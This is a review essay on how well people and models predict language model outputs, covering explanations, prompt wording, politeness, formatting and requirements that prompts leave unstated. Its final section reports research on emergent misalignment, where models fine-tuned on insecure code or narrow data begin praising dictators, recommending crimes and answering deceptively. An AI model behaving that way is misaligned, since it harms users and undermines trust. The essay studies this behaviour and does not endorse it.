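The simplest way to predict a model's answer to a changed question is to repeat its answer to the starter question. Hong and Roth call this habit anchoring and treat it as a bias, but over their full set of questions it would give the right prediction about 54% of the time, averaged over the seven types of edit. The models gave the same answer again about 65% of the time when the edit added facts, 60% when it replaced a word, and roughly half the time for the other types. Without explanations, participants predicted correctly 61% of the time, which is somewhat better, although the comparison is rough because they saw only a sample of the questions.

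Hong and Roth measured anchoring in two model judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, rather than in people. They measured it as the share of predictions that matched the first answer. With GPT-4's explanations, this share fell in most cases, usually by less than ten points. When GPT-4's first answer had been wrong, the share fell by 20 to 30 points on the model-written questions, while the change on the edited questions ranged from a one-point rise to a 15-point fall. With the explanations that Llama-3.3 gave after answering, however, GPT-4.1's predictions became slightly more likely to match a wrong first answer on five of the seven types.

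A judge that anchors less may not predict the model better. Hong and Roth regard repeating a wrong first answer as clearly undesirable, but a model that makes a mistake on one question may well make it again on a similar one. If GPT-4 wrongly answers that some animal can't swim, the best forecast of its next answer about that animal probably follows from the same mistake. A judge that drops the error because it knows the right answer is predicting the truth instead of the model's answer, which the human participants were told not to do.

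### When the answer is a whole text

Most people use language models to produce longer texts, which are harder to predict than answers to yes/no questions. Nobody can predict a summary word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested predictions about what a text will contain. GPT-4 Turbo summarized a news article and wrote an explanation of its approach, which might state that a summary should include the key event. A program split the explanation into separate points. Student annotators then checked whether each point applied to a different article, and whether it appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's summary of that article.

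On news, about 81% of the expected points appeared when the model explained its approach before writing and 89% when it explained afterwards. On medical advice, the figures were 51% and 59%. A small change in a medical question can alter the whole reply. In an example from the paper, someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly and train less hard, but if they add that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it. Newer models showed the same gap between news and medical advice. With GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84% to 93% on news and 48% to 66% on medical advice.

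These percentages are limited evidence about prediction. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help users predict summaries, but like Chen and colleagues, they had no condition without an explanation. Almost any reader expects a news summary to mention the key event, even if the model hasn't said it will. The low medical score could come partly from measurement error, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the news explanations. The researchers argue that measurement error doesn't explain most of the low score, because the score rose to 100% when they gave the model its earlier explanation and had it write the new output to match.

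### Are models better than people at predicting models?

In Hong and Roth's study, most of GPT-4.1's apparent improvement from reading explanations came from answering more often. When it read the step-by-step reasoning GPT-4 had written before answering, its accuracy rose from 54% to 70%, averaged over the seven types of question. The model judges seemed to gain far more from explanations than people did, but they could decline to guess, which the study counted as wrong, while people always had to choose. The share of questions GPT-4.1 answered rose from 64% to 81%, and its accuracy on those questions rose by less than two points. The increase in answering looks rather like the rise in human confidence.

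The comparison is fairer if the judge gets half a point whenever it declined to answer, as if it had flipped a coin. Its accuracy is then about 72% without the reasoning and 79% with it, compared with 61% and 63% for people. This suggests a strong model predicts GPT-4 better than these students did and benefits more from GPT-4's explanations. However, the judge was tested on the full set of questions, while people were tested on only a sample.

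The judges also weren't good stand-ins for people. On the questions both answered, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human guesses about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%, where random guessing would give 50%. The larger recent studies use only models as predictors, so their results may not carry over to human readers.

The largest of them is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions asked for a yes/no judgment about a person, such as whether a patient with certain traits has heart disease. The changed question came from the same real data set and differed in at most two traits. Five other models predicted the answer with and without the explanation. The explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and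 10.8 points. Because a predictor that is already good has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This was between 11% and 37%. The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's 28 people, who did a different and possibly harder task.

For 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. This rule implied that it would also continue straight if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved. Random variation between runs does not fully explain such cases. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, a predictor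 that always knew the most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%.

A model might have an advantage in predicting itself, since its answers come from its own weights. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict one simple property of a short output they would give. For example, given the start of a number sequence, a model had to say whether the next number it would add was even or odd, without first producing the number. Before training on this task, models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.4% accuracy on kinds of prompts it hadn't trained on.

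Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behavior, and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, to predict Llama's behavior from the same kind and number of examples. Llama's predictions were 17 points more accurate. They take this as evidence that a model can use information about itself that isn't in its training data. But the ability didn't extend to properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't make models better at related tasks that involve knowledge of themselves.

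Mayne and colleagues looked for the same advantage in explanations. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and measured how well predictors did with each. The model's own explanation led to a higher normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but the replacements provided around nine tenths of the benefit. An outsider who had seen the question and the answer could therefore have written most of what makes an explanation useful for prediction.

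Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger share that is specific to the model. Three small open models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5-mini predicted the wording of their answers to a second question about the same passage. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the rate of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4.5. In their study with yes/no questions, the two kinds of explanation helped the judges about equally. The extra benefit of reasoning written first probably depends on the task. Many of the questions here had no answer in the passage, and the reasoning often showed whether the model treated the passage as containing one.

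The wording mattered much less than the content. Naming the one sentence of the passage that most influenced the answer, in a clumsy fixed template, improved prediction by 10 to 17 points. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the selected evidence as a fluent sentence added only about 2 points. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24 points for Llama-3 itself and by an average of 18 for the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage and the questions.

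## Do people, experts included, know which prompts work?

Anyone who chooses one wording of a prompt over another is predicting that it will work better. The evidence on how accurate these predictions are is mostly indirect. Researchers have watched people write prompts and counted how many worked, and they have tested popular prompt-writing advice. None of the studies below asked people to write down a prediction before running the prompt, so we have to infer what they expected from the prompts they chose and what they said afterwards.

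### Instructing a model as if it were a person

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched people with no AI expertise try to build a chatbot that gives cooks a recipe. The participants used BotDesigner, the researchers' own tool for building chatbots on GPT-3 with written instructions alone. Millions of people had tinkered with instructing a language model by then, and according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the question was whether all of them could also design effective instructions and build robust applications.

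Participants mostly couldn't tell which prompts worked. They avoided systematic testing and instead tried whatever occurred to them, looked at the reply and moved on. They expected the model to take instruction as a person would, and they drew general conclusions from very few replies. These two habits are related, because a person who follows an instruction once has usually understood it and will follow it again, whereas a model that follows it in one run may ignore it in the next.

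Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, ran a larger and more controlled experiment with 120 students at three American colleges and universities who had passed one introductory programming course. Each student got 8 of 48 short problems like the ones in that course. For each problem, the student saw examples of a program's inputs and correct outputs (in one problem, the program had to raise every number in a list to a given power) and described the program in English. The researchers gave examples instead of a written task so that students couldn't copy the task into the prompt. Codex, an OpenAI model, turned the description into code, automatic tests showed whether the code was right, and the student could edit the description and try again.

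Only 24% of the submissions produced a working program. Students eventually solved 57% of their problems, in one case after 32 attempts, even though they had passed a course that required them to write such programs themselves.

Some of these successes were luck. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much by running the students' prompts repeatedly on StarCoder, an open model nearly as capable as Codex, and found that the average prompt produced working code 22% of the time. A prompt with that success rate has about a 71% chance of working at least once in five tries, so a student who makes five small edits may credit the last one with a success that came from trying repeatedly. In 107 cases students sent the same prompt more than once, and in 86 of them Codex wrote a different function. "If I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" one student asked. Students also edited a prompt and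 got exactly the same wrong code back in 104 submissions, and this happened to 72 of the 120 students at least once.

When interviewers asked how the model worked, 46 students described some kind of keyword search, in which the model looks for words such as "if" or "return" and fetches the matching code. Another 13 thought it worked through the prompt line by line. Students who believed in keywords added technical terms to their prompts. This often helped, but the actual reason was that the model had learned from text that programmers wrote. Another student switched to technical terms hoping for better results, but admitted that "there wasn't really any evidence behind that." The 19 students who guessed that the model was something like ChatGPT or Codex had an average success rate of 27%, compared with 22% for the rest.

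Students also misjudged which problems were hard to put into a prompt. They most often named the mathematics problems as the easiest but solved only 54% of them, and they most often named the problems on nested structures as the hardest but solved 68% of those. Practice didn't measurably help. Students who saw a problem at the end of the session did no better on it than students who saw it at the start, though the session lasted only 75 minutes and the comparison could have missed a small improvement.

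In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these failures happen because students lack technical vocabulary or because they don't realize how much information the model needs. The results favored the second explanation. Whether a prompt contained the necessary information predicted success, while the choice of technical words mattered much less. This fits a common mistake in conversation, where speakers leave out what they assume the listener already knows. It also suggests that students who believed in keywords were working on the wrong part of the prompt.

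GPT-3 and Codex are now several generations old, and the success rates in these studies are out of date. A current coding model would probably solve most introductory course problems even from a vague description. The students' habits may persist, since they came from how people instruct each other. There is little newer evidence on teaching people to prompt. Tran (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tested a 45-minute lesson for people with no background in computer science. The lesson probably improved their ability to specify what a program should do, but only modestly, and the researchers suggest that the skill may take more time and practice.

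### Testing by feel

Most experienced users don't run controlled tests either. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all AI specialists or other technical workers, and 82% said they judge models by trying their own prompts and looking at the results. In this practice, called "vibe-testing", people mostly try tasks from their own work and compare two models' answers side by side. The respondents were volunteers recruited on social media, who are likely to be keener on experimenting than most users, so the 82% probably overstates how common the practice is.

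Vibe-testing can be a good way to find out which model suits one person's prompts, but generalizing from it causes problems. Itzhak and colleagues had a model rewrite standard programming problems to suit invented users, such as a beginner learning Python. Other models then compared two systems' answers from that user's point of view. For the beginner, one of the two systems won 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 77% on the rewritten ones, and 6% after a neutral rewording that didn't adapt the problems to anyone. So two people who report opposite experiences with the same pair of models may both be right about their own prompts. However, no real beginner took part in the comparison, and the models' judgments of what a beginner would like may be wrong.

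### What search experts expected

We might expect people who write prompts for a living to do better. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues worked at Microsoft, where language models had judged Bing search results since late 2022. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2024), they asked a version of GPT-4 to rate how relevant documents were to searches, and compared its ratings with those of trained human assessors on 3,000 search-document pairs.

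They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters would agree on half the documents by chance but actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The researchers chose five optional additions to a basic prompt and tested all 32 combinations. This let them measure the average effect of each addition across all combinations of the other four.

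| Addition to the prompt | Average change in κ |
|---|---|
| Rate topic and trustworthiness separately before the overall score | +0.21 |
| Explain which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
| Describe the search in a full sentence | +0.01 |
| Give the model a role, "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Produce scores from five imaginary raters | −0.13 |

Thomas and colleagues write that the last two results went against their expectations, and they had sensible reasons for including these additions. Google publishes long guidelines for search quality raters, so giving the model that role was a quick way to point it to material it had probably seen in training. Averaging several raters is a standard way to reduce error in human judgments, and the team had found it useful with models before.

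That second reason holds only if the raters make their mistakes independently, but the model writes its five scores one after another in a single output, with the earlier scores in its context. Thomas and colleagues knew this and still expected a gain. They had also found that human raters do better when they judge several aspects before giving an overall score, and this led to their most successful addition. Experience with human raters suggested both the best and the worst of the five additions, and the text of the prompts didn't show which was which.

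These choices made a large difference. The worst of the 32 prompts reached a κ of 0.20 and the best reached 0.64. Crowd workers in an earlier study of the same document collection had reached between 0.24 and 0.52, so the model could look worse or better than crowd workers depending on the prompt.

The effects also depended on each other. The researchers report that the role and the imaginary raters improved agreement when a prompt included both, but their own results don't support this. The prompt with only these two additions scored 0.20, while the prompt with none of the five scored 0.38. The role lowered agreement by 0.01 to 0.10 in 15 of the 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in that sentence. It made almost no difference in the remaining pair, which had all four other additions. This is fairly strong evidence against using that sentence with that model, but much weaker evidence against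 giving models roles in general, because the study tested only one role in one wording.

### Forty-two ways to give the same instruction

Thomas and colleagues produced 42 paraphrases of the instructions in their best prompt. Agreement ranged from 0.50 for the worst paraphrase to 0.72 for the best, a spread more than five times as large as the average effect of the role. They saw no way to tell from the texts which versions would do better, or why.

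The researchers print extracts from the original and from a paraphrase that scored 0.72. The original has a formal scale on which 2 means "highly relevant, very helpful for this query." The paraphrase calls the same score a "great match" and uses shorter sentences. A reader asked to choose between them might well prefer the original, which is more precise. The paraphrase also leaves out the original's statement that a document scored 0 should never appear for the search. Some of the 0.08 gain over the original could come from such small differences in meaning. Prompt sensitivity refers to changes in output that come from wording or format alone, so paraphrases like these measure it only roughly.

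Testing let the experts find the best wording, which they couldn't pick by reading. Thomas and colleagues split their 3,000 documents at random into two halves, chose the paraphrase that did best on the first half, and checked it on the second. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt on the second half 989 times, and the same paraphrase came first 838 times. The differences between paraphrases were therefore stable for this model on this task, even though nobody could explain them. But all the documents came from one collection, and the result doesn't show that the winner would stay ahead on another collection or with a new version of the model.

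A search like this is harder without thousands of labeled examples. One experienced prompt engineer, the author of a widely used prompting guide, documented a case with only 121. The task was to find posts on an online support forum whose writers felt trapped in an unbearable situation, which is a warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained people had already labeled the posts. The engineer measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant posts that the model flagged). F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

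At first the model gave mental health advice instead of labels, and the engineer had to switch to another model. The first prompt that gave usable labels had an F1 of 0.40. It found every relevant post, but three out of four posts it flagged were false alarms. Adding ten labeled examples raised F1 to 0.45. After 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours of work, the best prompt reached 0.53.

Much of the progress is hard to tell from noise, because running the same prompt again could change F1 by as much as 0.04, even with the model's randomness settings at zero. A gain of 0.05 from a new idea is barely larger than that. Some details also mattered for reasons the engineer could not have foreseen. The engineer had accidentally pasted an email explaining the project's goals into the prompt twice. Removing the second copy made the results worse, and so did replacing the names in the email with other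 names. This one case is not enough to recommend pasting an email twice, but it does show that an expert can unknowingly make a prompt worse by tidying it up.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Users have long argued about whether being polite to a model improves its answers. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field answer about 65% of these questions correctly. The researchers put either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question" before each question, and ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o and on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

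On average, politeness made little or no difference. The study used three standards for passing a question: a correct answer in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. GPT-4o's pass rates with the two wordings never differed by more than four percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini's pass rate was about six points higher with "Please" under the 51-run standard, the only significant difference among the six comparisons.

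The results were different for single questions. With one of the two wordings, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often on one question and 63 points less often on another.

Both results can hold because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in the average. Suppose "Please" raises the success rate on one question from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 80% to 20%. The average is 50% with or without "Please", but the wording determines which question the model usually gets right. Advising people to say "please" therefore won't raise the average, but it would be a mistake to conclude that wording doesn't matter, because it affects the results on many individual questions.

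The large gaps need some caution, because Meincke and colleagues picked the ten largest in each direction from 198 questions and did not correct for the selection. If a question has a true success rate of 50% with both wordings, two sets of 100 runs will typically differ by about 7 points by chance, and the largest chance gap among 198 such questions would be around 20 points. The 20 listed gaps range from 22 to 63 points, and 17 of them remain significant under a strict correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of questions. So wording does appear to affect success on single questions, though the most extreme gaps are probably somewhat overstated, as the largest of many noisy measurements tend to be.

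That calculation assumes that the 100 runs were independent, and there is some reason to doubt it. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. At zero the software should always take the most probable token, so differences between runs must come from elsewhere, such as small differences in how the company's servers do the arithmetic. Those could affect a whole batch of runs at once. Running each wording again on another day would show how many of the gaps persist.

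Even at this setting, the model was far from consistent. With the standard prompt for this test, GPT-4o got about 47% of the questions right in most of the 100 runs, but only 30% right in every run. Meincke and colleagues point out that 30% is not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison understates the model's performance, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row. The 25% figure applies only to a guesser who picks one answer and repeats it.

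Telling the model how to phrase its final answer helped more than politeness did. The standard prompt includes a sentence that does this. When the researchers removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell from 30% to about 21%, but the share it got right in most runs hardly changed. The sentence seems to have made the answers more consistent without making the model better at science, which is useful if a program has to process the answers. Meincke and colleagues expect the value of such instructions to vary with the model and the setting.

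A larger study of tone found a clearer effect. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, written at five levels of politeness, on five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompts followed a polite conversation, a rude one or none. Polite prompts raised the average quality of the replies by up to 11%, but the best tone depended on the language. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. Llama 3 reacted most strongly to tone, and GPT-4o mini was less affected by rudeness.

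These findings are compatible with the test on science questions, because the two teams measured different things. Mehta and colleagues scored replies on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity, and a model could easily answer a rude prompt more curtly but just as accurately. The 11% figure is also an upper limit from a large set of combinations, so it has the same selection problem as the largest gaps between "Please" and "I order you". Still, advice learned from prompting in English may be bad advice for a colleague who writes in Hindi.

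### Craft or science?

Results like these have given prompting a poor reputation among researchers, many of whom treat it as a collection of tricks. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue against this view and distinguish prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineering looks for the best prompt for one model and one task, often by trial and error, without trying to explain why it works. Prompt science varies the input systematically to find regularities in a model's behavior, and it must make claims that an experiment could refute. Their example is that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on math tests.

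Holtzman and Tan's main argument is historical. Researchers discovered several of the most important abilities of language models by trying prompts, before anyone understood what happened inside the models. In the best-known case, step-by-step reasoning, researchers found in 2022 that models solved more math problems when the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, and then that a short phrase could have a similar effect. Companies later built the idea into the training of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Holtzman and Tan complain that successful prompting methods get a new name once they are built into training, so prompting never gets the credit.

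Holtzman and Tan also describe how researchers can use prompts to correct mistakes in earlier prompting research. One group explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported striking new abilities. A second group then varied the tasks carefully and found that some of these abilities were narrower than they had looked. For example, the model could decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet, but it had trouble encoding one. Both groups used only prompts. Holtzman and Tan think a science of behavior should work this way, much as a biologist studies an animal by changing its surroundings and watching what it does.

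The case is strong as a defense of the method. Thomas and colleagues followed its recommendations when they switched five features on and off in every combination, as did Meincke and colleagues when they repeated each question 100 times. Holtzman and Tan list work by Meincke and colleagues among the criticism that has led people to distrust prompting, but the politeness experiment is good prompt science by their own definition, since it tested a popular claim and found no general effect.

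Holtzman and Tan's argument defends prompting as a science better than it defends prompting as a skill. They say they want to find behavior that was unlikely beforehand but predictable afterwards. The second half of this fits the evidence well, since the best paraphrase in the search study kept winning on new documents. But the first half amounts to admitting that people don't foresee these effects. Someone can run excellent experiments on prompts and still not know which of two untested wordings will work better. A chemist can often predict how an untested compound will behave, because chemistry has a theory connecting a compound's structure to its properties. Prompt science has found regularities but doesn't yet have much of a theory connecting a text to its effect.

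It is also unclear how long the regularities last. An animal species stays much the same over a biologist's career, but a model may go out of use within two years, and its successor has different weights. A testable claim about "let's think step by step" can be true of the models of 2022 and out of date by 2025. Holtzman and Tan point out that models are in some ways easier to study than people, because researchers can run many experiments on the same subject in parallel and make its behavior almost deterministic. But GPT-4o gave mixed answers to many questions even at a temperature of zero, and the engineer's scores on the forum posts varied between identical runs.

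### Which advice has survived, and do newer models need it?

The best-supported advice is about what a prompt contains. Beginners did better when their prompts included the information the model needed, and the search experts gained most by telling the model which aspects to judge and what counts as relevant. Advice about tone and roles has less support. Politeness had no general effect on accuracy, and the one role that the search experts tried made agreement slightly worse. But these tests used models from 2023 to early 2025, and each covered a narrow range of tasks, so they don't rule out that some roles or tones help.

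Advice to ask for step-by-step reasoning has not always held up. The engineer who worked on the forum posts also helped compare six prompting techniques on 2,800 multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding a phrase that asked for reasoning gave worse results than just asking the question, whichever phrase they used. Giving the model examples with the reasoning written out worked best. So, at least on this mix of subjects, the phrase was unreliable even on a model of the generation it is supposed to have helped. It is now largely redundant for models trained to reason at length before every answer.

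This suggests a rough rule for newer models. Training can replace advice about how to work, because the same advice applies to everyone's questions and a company can build it in. The user still has to supply facts that only they have, such as who will read a report or which of two sensible behaviors a program should have. Without them, even a better model can only guess, though its guesses may be more accurate.

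The experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, with models as recent as GPT-5.1, offers some support for the view that phrasing alone matters less than it did. They compared GPT-5.1 with two other models on programming problems for four invented users. Neutral rewording changed each model's win rate by at most seven percentage points, while rewriting the problems to fit the user changed it by as much as 85. The larger effect is unsurprising because the second kind of rewriting changes what the prompt asks for. But these win rates are averages over many problems, which can hide large effects on single ones. The average effect of "Please" was also close to zero, despite gaps of 60 points on single questions.

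## Why can a plain text have an effect its reader does not expect?

Replacing "Please" with "I order you" changed GPT-4o's success rate on a few science questions by about 60 percentage points, and nobody could have identified those questions from the two phrases alone. Researchers have found several causes for such surprises, but many of their experiments used models that are now obsolete, and only some of the results carry over to models from 2025 and 2026.

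### Changes that leave the meaning alone

People tend to assume that a prompt works best when it is short, natural and made of common words. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested this with 550 prompts, grouped into sets whose versions differ only in one grammatical feature or one word. One set includes "Do you find this movie review positive?", "Did you find this movie review positive?" and "Do you find this movie critique positive?" They ran the prompts on five open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, using six collections of test questions.

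Such changes moved accuracy by up to 17 points. OPT 30B classified short film reviews correctly 82% of the time when the prompts used "may" and 66% when they used "might". The odd English of prompts like "Might you find this movie review positive?" could be part of the reason, but odd wording didn't always hurt. OPT-IML 30B, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, classified long film reviews correctly 89% of the time when the prompts said "review" and 93% when they said "commentary", even though most of its training instructions for this task contained the word "review".

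The standard measure of how natural a text is for a model is its perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and a more predictable text has a lower value. If low perplexity led to good results, a writer could check a prompt without running the task. But on one test of whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy rose with perplexity for LLaMA 30B (a correlation of 0.46) and fell with it for OPT 30B (−0.59), although the two models are the same size. Leidinger and colleagues found no consistent link with prompt length, word frequency or the number of meanings a word has, either.

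Good prompts also didn't carry over from one data set to another. The best prompt for OPT-IML 1.3B on long film reviews was "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie", which gave 97.6% accuracy. With the same prompt, the model did barely better than chance on short film reviews.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words and changed only the formatting, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the style of numbering. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. In one task, a small Llama 2 model had to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. With a colon after the labels "passage" and "answer", it was right 4% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. With a space in place of each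 colon, it was right 83% of the time.

The effects of small format edits didn't add up in a regular way. Sclar and colleagues made one small change to a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the same as if the three formats had been in random order. So if one edit improves accuracy, that is no reason to expect that the next one will too.

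These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the gap sizes are probably out of date. GPT-3.5, the strongest model that Sclar and colleagues tested, already had a slightly smaller median gap (6.4 points, even across 320 formats), though its gap still reached 56 points on one task. The tests of polite prompts suggest that some sensitivity remains in newer models, at least on single questions.

### When an instruction's meaning hardly matters

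A reader expects an instruction to work because of what it means. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether this is true in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some of their prompts described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others asked for a different task, such as deciding whether a sentence is sports news, or put a remark about boiling fish stock between the two sentences.

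Models learned the task just as fast with the remark about stock as with a proper instruction. Each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction, but the kind differed between models.

In most of these runs, the researchers also trained the model on between 4 and 256 solved examples, which changed its weights and could teach it the task whatever the instruction said. GPT-3 received its examples in the context instead, which left its weights unchanged, and the remark about stock made no practical difference there either. Without any examples, most models did barely better than chance whatever the prompt. Only T0++, the model trained on the largest collection of instructions, had clearly different results for each kind of prompt. This was an early sign that training on instructions makes their meaning matter more, and companies have since done a great deal of such training.

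*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) separated a text's wording from its effect more completely. Before a model processes a text, the software turns each token into a list of numbers. Khashabi and colleagues adjusted these numbers directly until GPT-2 did well on a task such as classifying film reviews, while keeping them close to the numbers for an unrelated text, such as the definition of a different task. Across five tasks and 62 unrelated texts, this requirement lowered accuracy by about 2% or less on average. Someone who translated the numbers back into the nearest words would have read the unrelated text almost word for word.

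Nobody can type a prompt like that, because a typed word always becomes its own fixed list of numbers. The result is a reason to be cautious about translating machine-tuned prompts back into English, but is very weak evidence about instructions that people write.

### What a prompt leaves out

Even a model that follows every instruction has to make many choices that the prompt doesn't mention. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, should probably warn people about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers measured how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met the stated requirements and how often they met the unstated ones.

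On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out, but cases varied widely. In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 71% for formatting habits, such as opening with a summary, presumably because the models had already learned these in training. It was 23% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as the weather warning.

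A reader can't see these habits in the prompt, and the people who write prompts don't seem to know them well. Some of the 60 requirements came from developers' published prompts, and the models met 65% of those without any instruction. Many of the developers' sentences therefore asked for something the model would have done anyway, and had almost no effect on that model.

### Other instructions, new versions and chance

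A sentence that has no effect now may be useful later, because a model's default behavior changes between versions. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. When a requirement was unstated, compliance dropped by more than 20% after an update in 5.9% of the comparisons, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that is easy to skim. A developer who switched to the August version would have seen the replies change without editing the prompt.

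The effect of an instruction also depends on the other instructions in the prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed nearly every requirement when it was given alone, but when a prompt stated 19 of them, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama met 79.7%. Some failures came from conflicts, since a formatting rule can conflict with a rule that the text be easy to skim. In other cases there was no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's success on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81 points, which a writer could not have predicted from that instruction alone.

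Chance adds to all this, since even an identical prompt can get different answers from one run to the next.

### Narrow training, broad changes

In all of these experiments, the text had an unexpected effect on behavior it was meant to control, but training data can also change behavior it never mentions. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

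Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and that existing accounts of training and safety couldn't explain it. An accidental discovery is weaker evidence of poor foresight than a failed written forecast, but it suggests that the researchers weren't looking for anything of the kind. More than a year after the discovery, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) still describes the ability to predict how trained behavior spreads as lacking and reliant on rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

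Those rules of thumb are hard to apply to a new case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised the rate of deceptive answers by 23 points, but it also cites a study that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models were fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance or sports, and 27% to 35% of their answers to prompts on other subjects were misaligned. Even harmless data can have some effect. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences and counted 4.5% to 5.9% of their coherent answers as misaligned. Other researchers had reported rates around 4% after training on insecure code.

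Li and colleagues argue that these shifts can be predicted from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the activations for the training data and for 822 questions from chatbot users, chosen because a model could answer them harmfully. They then measured how far each question's activations lay from the center of the training data's activations. After fine-tuning, the questions nearest the center tended to get the most malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data.

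This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 questions and comes from the layer of each model where the link was strongest. The pattern did appear in many layers, however, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict scores afterwards. A person who reads only the training data doesn't see these activations.

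The format of the training data also affected misalignment. One data set contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues kept the content but turned each question into a request for a small program that returns the same sentence. Format changes like this one reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

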